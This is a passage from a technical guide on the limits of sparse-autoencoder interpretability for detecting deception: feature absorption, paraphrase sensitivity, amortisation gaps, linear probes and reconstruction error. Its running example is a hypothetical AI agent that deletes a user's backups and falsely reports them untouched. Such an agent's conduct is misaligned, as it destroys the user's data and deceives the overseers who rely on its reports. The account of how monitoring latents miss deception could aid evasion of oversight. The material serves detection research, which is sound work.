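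Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a best case, since every artificial feature is exactly a direction, as SAEs assume, while real features may not be. But they had to guess how much real features overlap and how often one implies another, so the 0.88 isn't an estimate for any actual model.

### From spelling to deception

Chanin and colleagues list deceptive behaviour among the cases where investigators would need a latent to catch every instance, but they tested only spelling. Their derivation isn't limited to spelling, because it needs only a general concept, a specific one that implies it, and a penalty on active latents. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption based on word meaning, in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents,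 its counterpart was silent on "Lily" because a separate latent was active on the name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents still had a general latent without such gaps.

The absorption rates are much harder to transfer to deception. "Short" starts with S every time it appears, so the specific feature always implies the general one, and common words often have latents of their own. Few kinds of text are deceptive every time. Most denials and reassurances are sincere, and a latent for reassurances that also carried the deception direction would add error to every sincere one. The toy experiments suggest that when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one, the general latent would weaken more often than it would fall silent. The BatchTopK dictionary's absorption rate of 0.49 would then be too high for deception. It could also be too low, because deception takes many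 forms and a large dictionary might have latents for dozens of them. Settling this would require examples of deception labelled as reliably as a list of words starting with S.

The spelling results show that a latent can look like a good detector and still miss clear cases for reasons that can't be inferred from its label. An investigator should therefore treat a silent "deception" latent as weaker evidence that deception was absent than the label suggests, but should not assume a particular miss rate.

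### Finding the latent that took over

In the backups case, suppose the dictionary has a "deception" latent that is inactive on the agent's message that the backups are untouched. It also has a latent that is active on news stories about cover-ups, in which officials falsely deny something. Cover-ups nearly always involve deception and are common in web text, so this latent could have absorbed the deception direction. If a language model has labelled it "official statements on scandals", an investigator searching for deception would probably skip it, and would find the general latent inactive.

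Retraining the dictionary on invented transcripts of lying agents, the remedy for rare concepts, could add to the problem. The dictionary may gain a latent for false status reports, and the general deception latent may then stop firing on those reports. But the investigators would know to look for the new latent.

An investigator can search for an absorbing latent without relying on labels. The method needs a direction *p* for the general concept, preferably from a linear probe trained on labelled honest and deceptive text. For each latent active on the suspicious tokens, the investigator calculates its share of that direction in the activation:

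$$c_i = \frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

Chanin and colleagues propose a minimum share as a faster substitute for ablation. Suppose that *x*·*p* is 1.0 on the word "untouched". A cover-up latent with a value of 6 and an overlap of 0.15 contributes 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, a share of 90%, even though its direction is mostly about something else. A latent with a value of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.6 contributes 0.03, a share of 3%. Ranking by overlap alone would reverse their order. Several latents may also split the direction, so the investigator should look at the combined share of the top few.

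Without labelled examples, the general latent's decoder direction can stand in for *p*, because absorption left that decoder unchanged in the phishing example. The investigator can also look for gaps before any incident occurs. In the phishing example, the two latents' decoders have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the general latent's encoder gives zero on the specific latent's direction. If the latents were separate, both numbers would be zero. Scanning the dictionary for latents that overlap with the general decoder but produce zero in its encoder would identify latents that may be causing gaps. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this kind of mismatch between encoder and decoder, but warn that it can have other causes.

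Another check is to compare the result with that of a smaller dictionary for the same layer. If the smaller dictionary's deception latent is active on the agent's message and the larger dictionary's is silent, absorption is a likely explanation, as it was for "Lily".

To test a suspected latent, the investigator can repeat the experiment on "short", ablating the latent once as it is and once with the deception direction removed from it. If only the first ablation changes the agent's behaviour, the deception component was responsible for the effect. If the probe reads close to zero on the message, there was no deception signal along that direction for another latent to absorb, so absorption is not needed to explain why the general latent did not fire.

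## Why can a rewording switch a latent off?

A latent can also miss a clear case when no other latent has absorbed its direction. Every activation rule sets readings below some cutoff to zero, and rewording the text can move a reading across it. The agent in the backups case wrote that the backups were "untouched". If it had written "I left your backups alone", a concealment latent from the same dictionary might have appeared on the investigator's list.

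### How reliably latents respond to similar text

Feature sensitivity is the probability that a latent active on one text stays active on a paraphrase:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

Here *Aᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if latent *i* is active on text *x* and 0 otherwise, and *x′* is a random paraphrase of *x*. A latent with a sensitivity of 0.6 switches off for four in ten paraphrases.

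Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents on new passages instead of strict paraphrases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten more with the same properties, and counted how many of the ten activated the latent. The method doesn't use a label for the latent, so a bad label can't lower the score.

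In a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million latents, a separate automated test rated 1,347 of the latents examined as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples, so most of the misses were due to the latents rather than to poorly matched passages.

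Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption, also lost sensitivity as they grew.

These averages are probably too high for an incident. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often failed to activate on its own examples once the text was cut to about ten tokens on either side. The two filters removed 51% of latents from the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The second filter tends to remove latents that need a long context. A latent for false status reports would presumably need one, since whether a report is false depends on what the agent did earlier.

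### The cutoff between active and silent

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such misses in TopK dictionaries, which keep only the *k* highest readings. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts, and checked each paraphrase by hand. They sorted latents by how often they were active and called those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations "rare".

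Researchers usually raise *k* when they enlarge a TopK dictionary. Going from 3,072 latents with *k* = 32 to 12,288 latents with *k* = 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585. To find out which change was responsible, Huang and colleagues trained every combination of three sizes and three values of *k*. Sensitivity barely depended on size, but averaged over the sizes it fell steadily with *k*:

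| *k* | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

At 12,288 latents, the squared reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as *k* rose, so someone choosing the dictionary with the lowest error would have picked the one whose rare latents were least reliable.

The last column counts texts on which the *k*th and (*k*+1)th readings differ by less than 0.01. More places on the list mean that the last few go to latents with nearly equal readings, and a small change in the activation can reorder them. Huang and colleagues measure how exposed a latent is by its margin, the distance between its reading *aᵢ* and the cutoff *cᵢ*:

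$$m_i = a_i - c_i$$

The cutoff *cᵢ* is the highest reading outside the top k in a TopK dictionary, and the latent's own threshold in a JumpReLU dictionary. A paraphrase that lowers the margin by more than its original value, *mᵢ*, switches the latent off, even if the model represents the meaning almost as strongly as before.

To test this, they divided the entries on the original texts' lists into eight equal groups by margin and counted how many left the list after paraphrasing.

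| Margin on the original text | Lost after paraphrasing | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.16 to 0.34 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.34 to 0.56 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31 to 2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.10 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

The 94.1% probably overstates the problem. The groups add up to almost exactly 128 entries for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they cover latents of every frequency and seem to include entries with readings below zero, which ReLU would have set to zero anyway. Huang and colleagues also score how well the margin separates lost latents from kept ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report 0.728 for this layer, but the rates in the table would imply about 0.90. The lower score presumably comes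 from a stricter set of cases. By that score, the margin is a useful guide but a weaker one than the table suggests.

The pattern also appears under JumpReLU. In a public Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the latents closest to their thresholds and 1.5% of those farthest away.

### What the cutoff study leaves open

Even the least common latents in Huang's "rare" group are active on one activation in 200, which is 500,000 times the invented frequency used earlier for false status reports (one token in 100 million). In the largest dictionary, about 8,800 of the 11,900 working latents were too rare for this group, so the averages leave out nearly three-quarters of them.

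The evidence that rarity itself causes low sensitivity is also weak. Latents active on 5% to 50% of activations lost about as much sensitivity along the usual scaling path, falling from 0.683 to 0.617. Only the most common group stayed reliable, and it contained 24 latents in the largest dictionary. Tian and colleagues, whose sample included much rarer latents, found almost no correlation between frequency and sensitivity.

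The two teams disagree about the effect of L0. Tian and colleagues found that, at a fixed dictionary size, a higher L0 went with slightly higher sensitivity. One possible reason for the disagreement is that raising *k* makes latents active more often, so some that were below the 0.5% floor at *k* = 32 enter the rare group at *k* = 128, and Huang and colleagues were partly comparing different latents. Another is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the dictionary, although they had trained it on single tokens. Nobody has settled the matter, so an investigator should measure sensitivity on the dictionary in use.

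### Training latents to stay on the list

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. Their training method adds a penalty whenever a latent that was active on the original text fails to stay clearly ahead of its competitors on the paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_i\left[\gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right]_+$$

*B*(*x′*) is a smoothed maximum of the readings just below the cutoff, γ is the required lead, and negative values in the bracket are set to zero. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. A cruder method that widened the gap at the cutoff on every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive.

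The gain was smaller on a Qwen model, at 1.7 points, and sensitivity fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. Part of the gain may also come from latents firing more often even on unrelated text. In a related test on GPT-2, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. For an investigator, much of the extra detection power would come with extra false alarms.

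### One pass through the encoder

A reading can also be too low because the encoder computes each latent's value in a single step, without accounting for what the other latents explain. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best combination of latents separately for each activation. An SAE avoids that search by learning one encoder for all inputs, an approach called amortised inference. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

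For example, suppose a file-status latent A has direction (1, 0), a concealment latent B has direction (−0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions. If the model combines A at strength 2 with B at strength 1, the activation is (1.4, 0.8). The encoder computes 1.4 for A and −0.2 for B, so B stays off under any of the usual activation rules. A search would start with A = 1.4, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.8). B's dot product with that remainder is 0.64, so the search would switch B on, raise A to compensate, and end close to A = 2 and B = 1.

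A trained encoder could learn different directions that fix this pair, but O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that it can't fix every pair when there are more features than dimensions. The encoder is linear before the activation rule, so when two features are present together, each one's reading is its own strength plus whatever the other contributes. Both readings are right only if those contributions are zero. If they were zero for every pair, the readings could vary independently, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. Levine's pentagon has five features in two dimensions, so it can't meet that condition.

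The theorem covers the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues note that a one-pass encoder can still succeed on most typical inputs, and earlier proofs show this under suitable conditions. They measured how much accuracy such an encoder loses on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra layer matched the true feature values almost 10% better than the standard encoder, and a search starting from the SAE's own values did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, adding the search to an SAE gave little benefit.

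### Familiar features in new combinations

The encoder learns from features that often occur together in its training text, and incidents can combine familiar features in new ways. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested the effect of new combinations on artificial data. In training, one target feature appeared only with features from the first half of a list. In testing, it appeared only with features from the second half, and a classifier had to decide from the recovered values whether the target was strong or weak.

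With the true dictionary, a separate search on each input was about 0.97 accurate with 50 to 10,000 features. SAEs did much worse, and their latents did not consistently beat a linear probe on the raw activations. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the search, recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. They conclude that the dictionary is the main limit, which fits O'Neill's finding that the search helped most when the dictionary was correct.

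On Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained together with the search classified ordinary text with 95.79% accuracy, compared with 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for a probe. The test did not include new combinations, because no public natural-text benchmark holds any out. A slower search is therefore worth trying on an incident input, but a second null result from the same dictionary adds little evidence.

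### Reading the scores before the cutoff

An investigator with the encoder's weights can compute the readings that the activation rule discarded. They are the values of *Wx* + *b* in the encoder formula, and they can be computed for every token of the suspicious message. For TopK, it helps to know the latent's rank and whether its reading is positive. For JumpReLU, the useful number is how far the reading is from the latent's threshold.

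In the first worked example, the concealment latent's value on "untouched" was 0.3, 0.2 below its threshold. Shortfalls of that size are common after rewording. In the Gemma-2-9B check, latents that barely exceeded their thresholds on the original text were on average 0.34 below them on the paraphrase, though the scale differs between dictionaries.

A near miss can also be leakage from a neighbouring feature, so the investigator needs the same latent's readings from honest runs of the same task. Suppose the latent averages 0.05 over 20 honest runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A reading of 0.3 would be about three standard deviations above that average and worth a closer look. If the honest runs also averaged 0.3, the reading would not be evidence of concealment. The investigator should choose the candidate latents before looking at the readings, because among thousands of latents and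 tokens some will be three standard deviations above average by chance.

These readings still come from the encoder, so they won't reveal a latent like B, which had a reading of −0.2 in the overlapping pair. Finding such a latent requires the search, which runs for 100 to 300 steps per activation. That takes a lot of compute for billions of training tokens but is manageable for one transcript.

### Rewording the incident

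The other check is to reword the input and run the dictionary again. In the simplest version, investigators keep the transcript up to the agent's final message, replace that message with each of ten paraphrases in turn, and record whether the concealment latent is active on any token of each paraphrase. Someone should read the paraphrases first, because rewording can change the claim, as when "I did not delete the backups" becomes "the backups are safe."

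If each paraphrase had an independent 0.47 chance of activating the latent, the held-out figure for rare latents in GPT-2, all ten would miss about 0.2% of the time. For a latent with a sensitivity of 0.2, they would all miss 11% of the time. The true chances are higher, because the latent has already missed once and the paraphrases share a transcript. Each extra paraphrase also adds another chance of a false alarm, so the investigator should put the same ten messages at the end of an honest transcript, where the backups are untouched, and compare the counts. Six activations in the original transcript and none in the honest one would be strong evidence that the latent tracks something about the false report, while six and five would suggest that it tracks the topic.

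The agent didn't write these replacement messages, so its activations on them may differ from its activations when it lied. A second version avoids this problem by rewording the user's request, letting the agent act again, and keeping only the runs in which it deletes the backups and denies it. This version takes more compute, and the agent may never repeat the behaviour.

If the latent stays inactive across all the rewordings, the null result becomes somewhat stronger. In the four-step calculation, raising the probability that the latent responds from 0.65 to 0.9 increases detection power from 0.28 to 0.39, so a suspicion of 50% falls to 39% instead of 43%. The change is small because rewording doesn't help if the dictionary lacks the latent.

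## Can a concept be in the model when it is not in the dictionary?

Yes. Researchers usually show this by training a linear probe on the same activations that the dictionary reads. The probe gives each activation *x* a single score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights *w* and bias *b* to labelled examples so that the concept raises the probe's score. The probe doesn't use latents, so it can find a direction that the dictionary left out. If the probe separates new examples well and no latent or small group of latents does, the concept is readable from the activations, and the dictionary has failed to isolate it.

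A common metric for such detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues ran this comparison in the project that produced their chat-trained dictionaries. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak had led the model to comply.

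The training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreak wording to some harmful prompts, such as role-play instructions or a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful by keeping the dangerous text but changing the task, for instance to counting its words.

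A second set of 3,850 prompts from other sources tested whether a detector would transfer. It included toxic-sounding requests that models often refuse by mistake, and it used two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that had not appeared in training.

A linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method did so well. Taking the probe's highest score across all tokens worked about as well as reading it only at the marker that ends the user's turn, perhaps because the model gathers its information about the request at that marker.

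The best single latent did much worse than the probe and could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents together could fit them, and as few as five closed most of the gap, but these small groups transferred distinctly worse than the probe. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half of the gap.

These scores flatter the dictionary as an investigative tool, because Smith and colleagues used thousands of labelled prompts to choose the latents.

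They also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation. These probes can use every active latent at once, so they test whether the information remains anywhere in the dictionary's output. The table shows how much lower their AUROC was than that of probes trained on the original activations.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
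|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC to about 0.95. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the activations misranked about one pair in a thousand, and the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one in twenty. The loss was negligible on familiar prompts, so an investigator who checked the dictionary only on those would have missed the problem.

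Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction discards relevant information. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the probe on the reconstruction was fitted only to the training prompts. Some other direction in the reconstruction might separate the unfamiliar prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of those prompts would test this.

### Why the dictionary did worse

The researchers give several possible reasons for the gap and guess that more than one contributes. The reasons have different implications for how to interpret a null result.

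Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no latent for it, and a search for one would find none on any harmful prompt. Smith and colleagues also consider whether the concept is just fuzzy and depends on the labelers' values, but that would make it hard to explain why the linear probe transferred so well.

The concept may also be simple, but the dictionary's latents may mix its components with other things. Or the dictionary may lack some of the components, as it lacks many rare concepts, so a sparse probe has to approximate them with the latents that exist. Better dictionaries might fix both problems.

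The last possibility is that the dictionary represents accidental patterns in the training prompts and their meaning equally well, so nothing would make a sparse probe favor the meaning. Smith and colleagues had already found such patterns. One of the best latents for separating the two sources responded to question marks, which separated them because only Alpaca contained questions. They cleaned the data before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe, since it would presumably have learned the same pattern.

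The reconstruction test helps separate these explanations. If harmful intent were only spread over many latents, a probe on the whole reconstruction should have matched a probe on the activations. It nearly did on familiar prompts, so spreading probably explains most of the single latent's failure. The larger loss on unfamiliar prompts suggests that some components were also missing from the reconstruction.

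This is one concept in one model, but other comparisons had similar results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly in Gemma 2 9B. When both methods read the last token of each prompt, SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. They had no consistent advantage when data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. Two of the paper's researchers also worked on the Gemma experiment, so the studies are not fully independent.

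In one case, a latent for the phrase "living room" detected it in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate at all on the French phrase. An investigator who had tested the latent only in English would have put too much weight on a null result from it.

### When the probe fails as well

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, or whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched dictionaries of 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 for the latents that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. They also trained linear probes on the same data.

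On SQuAD, at layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. The researchers then tested both on four other datasets: short passages in a similar style, yes-or-no questions, equations with or without an undefined variable, and questions about the ages of real or invented celebrities.

Neither the probe nor the latents transferred reliably. At layer 31, a few latents matched the probe on the short passages and did well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents failed on the yes-or-no questions. Both methods did well on the equations at layer 31 and considerably worse at layer 20.

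The researchers then looked more closely at layer 20 and found latents in the dictionary that did work for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. The standard procedure had missed them because it ranked latents by their performance on SQuAD, which has a different kind of question. Combining several of the latents picked on SQuAD improved the score there but not elsewhere.

An investigator could easily repeat this mistake. If the team in the backups case ranked latents on short stories about liars and then checked the top ten on the agent's transcript, all ten could be inactive while another latent, specific to software tasks, was active. Finding it would require labelled examples of software agents lying, which are much harder to get than stories.

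Probes for harmful intent transferred almost perfectly to new kinds of input, but probes for answerability didn't, so an investigator can't assume that a probe that does well on one kind of input will work on another. Results also got much worse when Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes-or-no questions. They suggest this is because the dataset's creators made its unanswerable questions by pairing passages with questions from similar examples, which covers only one way of being unanswerable.

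They also tried some of the available dictionaries for Llama 3 and found no latents for answerability. They attribute this to the dictionaries and don't conclude that Llama 3 can't tell which questions it can answer. That is a sensible reading, given how hard the search was in Gemma.

### What the reconstruction error contains

If the dictionary loses information about a concept, that information is in the reconstruction error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the error is made of. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text and fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the activation:

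$$e = Bx + r$$

The part *Bx* is the linear error, and the remainder *r* is the nonlinear error.

A feature with no latent should show up mostly in the linear error, while a latent that fails to activate should put at least part of the missed signal in the nonlinear error. Suppose a dictionary reproduces every feature perfectly except one, whose direction *d* has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The error on any token is then (*x*·*d*)*d*, which is a linear function of *x*, so the regression would predict it exactly. The concealment latent from the first worked example, by contrast, has a threshold of 0.5. The error along its direction equals the size of the concealment signal below 0.5 and drops to zero above it, which no linear function of *x* can reproduce.

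Real features overlap, so the division is never that clean. Engels and colleagues found that the linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary and the layer. That share fell as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, for a given L0, the linear part shrank while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. The researchers infer that most of the features without a latent are in the linear part, since only that part shrinks as the dictionary grows. When they extrapolated the trend to much larger dictionaries, some linear error remained, though such an extrapolation should be treated with caution.

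They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. Its latents were also about five percentage points easier for a language model to describe. These differences are modest, but both fit the idea that the linear error holds more ordinary features. The results also show that a second dictionary can recover some structure that the first one missed.

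The nonlinear error is harder to explain. Engels and colleagues tried replacing the encoder with a search on each activation, the remedy for the amortisation gap. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Their search kept the same number of active latents as the original encoder, so a faint feature would still have been left out in favour of stronger ones. Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the model on the result, prediction improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

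All these figures are averages over ordinary text. A concept that appears on one token in 100 million would almost certainly be missing from the sample, so an investigator can't learn from the averages what the error contained on the word "untouched".

A probe can answer that question for one concept. Since the reconstruction is *Df* + *c*, the probe's reading of an activation splits exactly into parts:

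$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot c + w \cdot e$$

Here *w*·*e* is the error's contribution to the probe's reading. On "untouched", the activation was (2.0, 0.3) and the dictionary reconstructed it as (2.0, 0). A probe with direction (0, 1) reads 0.3, all from the error. If hundreds of latents each contributed a little instead, the concept would be spread across the dictionary, as refusal was in Gemma. As with readings below the cutoff, the investigator should compare the result with honest runs.

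### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Some investigators use Anthropic's attribution graphs, which track the error explicitly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, which map how a model got from a prompt to a particular output token. The method replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons, one of the two main components in each layer, with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse dictionary whose latents each read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

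With the largest transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had limited the test to tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. To correct the mismatch when they study a single prompt, they add back the error at every layer and token, which makes the output exactly match the original model's.

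That exact match doesn't make the explanation complete. The correction is whatever the dictionary missed, so the match would be just as exact with a very poor dictionary.

In the graph, each correction appears as an error node, alongside nodes for active latents, input tokens and possible outputs. Each edge has a number giving the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an investigator can see from the graph that the error at some token strengthened a later latent, but not what in the prompt produced that error.

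The edges into a latent add up to its activation before the threshold, so an investigator can calculate how much of that activation came from error nodes. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "untouched" has a pre-threshold activation of 10, and error nodes supply 6 of it. The graph then leaves 60% of the latent's direct input unexplained, so concealment could have influenced it through the error nodes even if no latent for concealment appears in the graph. If error nodes supplied only 0.5 of the 10, the absence of a concealment latent would be stronger evidence that concealment did not contribute.

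A concept can also be missing from the graph for other reasons. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to make them readable, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, so the search should cover the unpruned graph. The method also takes the model's attention patterns (which earlier tokens each token draws information from) as given, so if a concept affected the answer only by changing those patterns, the graph would have no edges for that influence.

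In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a team at AI Safety Camp tested how much a related kind of graph relies on its error nodes. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with the subject of a phrase, such as "girls" in "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing certain error nodes in Gemma 2 2B with their average values destroyed the circuit's performance. Restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers fully recovered it.

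One explanation is that the error held partly computed information, which the model converted a few layers later into a form the dictionaries could represent. If so, a concept missing from one layer's dictionary may have a good latent in a later layer's dictionary, and an investigator should search several layers before reporting a null result. The team describes its findings as preliminary. It also trained linear probes on the error to test a rival explanation, that the error contains logical combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive.

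### What a probe leaves open

A probe that reads a concept from the activations doesn't show that the model used the concept, a point Lamsiyah and colleagues make about predictors in general. Activations carry a lot of information about the text, and a probe will use whatever distinguishes the labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to tell human writing from ChatGPT's and found that it was most active on punctuation. The ChatGPT passages in their data more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In the backups case, a probe trained on lies might respond to any firm denial, including a sincere one.

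Changing the activation along the probe's direction is a better test, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which editing one direction changed a model's answer. That direction combined a component that tracked the concept but did not affect the output with a normally dormant component that did. The edit changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using.

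Probes also learn the mistakes in their training labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On the mislabeled sentences, the single latent did considerably better than a linear probe trained on the dataset. The SAE was trained without labels, so the labeling errors did not affect it.

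Labels for deception would be harder to get right. To build a training set, someone has to decide which of an agent's false reports were lies rather than mistakes, which is what the investigators are trying to find out. They could instead instruct the agent to lie and use those transcripts, but lying on instruction may look different inside the model from lying unprompted.

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to make discoveries or study many questions about the same model. Smith and colleagues still found their dictionaries useful for discovery, and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. An investigator who suspects concealment should train a probe for it, and use the dictionary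 to look for mechanisms that nobody has suspected.

When investigators already suspect a particular concept, a null result from a good probe can be much stronger evidence than one from a dictionary search, because the probe avoids two of the steps at which the search can fail. Suppose the concept is readable at the chosen layer with probability 0.9, as in the four-step calculation, and a probe that can read it on test examples also responds on the incident 90% of the time. The probe's power is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a null result lowers a 50% suspicion to 17%, compared with 43% for the dictionary search. If the probe transfers as poorly as some answerability probes and responds on the incident only half the time, the suspicion falls to 37%.

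## Can high reconstruction error warn that the dictionary does not fit an input?

High reconstruction error can warn of a poor fit if the investigator knows how much error to expect. A dictionary that fits well on average can still fit one transcript badly. The investigator can measure the error on that transcript by running the dictionary over it once, without labels or a theory of what went wrong.

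### Measuring the error on one input

For each token *t*, the investigator divides the squared error by the activation's squared distance from μ, the mean activation over the dictionary's training text:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_t = \frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - \mu \rVert^2}$$

This is FVU for a single activation. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to single images. A value of 0.3 means little on its own, because a small dictionary on a difficult layer may leave that much variance unexplained on every input. The investigator therefore converts it to a percentile, the share of tokens in a reference set with a lower FVU.

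The meaning of the percentile depends on the reference set. If the set is a sample of the dictionary's training text, the 99th percentile means that the dictionary reproduces this token worse than almost everything it learned from. If the set is ordinary traffic in the same format, it means that the dictionary reproduces the token unusually badly even for that format. In the backups case, the ordinary traffic would be transcripts in which the same agent did similar jobs and reported on them truthfully. An error that is extreme compared with the training text but ordinary compared with those transcripts suggests that the dictionary fits the whole format badly, while an error that is extreme compared with both suggests that something in this transcript is unusual.

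Raw squared error is largest on tokens with long activations, simply because there is more to reproduce. Dividing it by the squared distance from the mean, which gives the FVU, makes tokens close to the mean look bad because the divisor is small. A squared error of 9 gives an FVU of 0.9 when the squared distance is 10 and 0.09 when it is 100. Both numbers are worth checking. If one direction dominates the layer, like the one that carried 78% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, the investigator should remove it from the activation and the reconstruction before computing either number.

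Special tokens need their own reference sets. In many language models, the first token of a sequence has an activation with a much larger norm than the rest. The markers that open and close a turn never appear in plain web text, so a dictionary's training text may contain no examples to compare them with, and the investigator has to use the same marker in other transcripts. Leaving the markers out would be a mistake, because the model may gather information at those tokens, as Gemma 2 seemed to do with harmful intent.

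An agent's final message may come 40,000 tokens into its context, while researchers usually train dictionaries on much shorter passages, so the ordinary traffic used for comparison should come from a similar depth. The model chooses each token using the activation on the one before, so an investigator asking why the agent wrote "untouched" should check the error on the preceding token. The error on "untouched" itself bears on what the model represented after reading that word.

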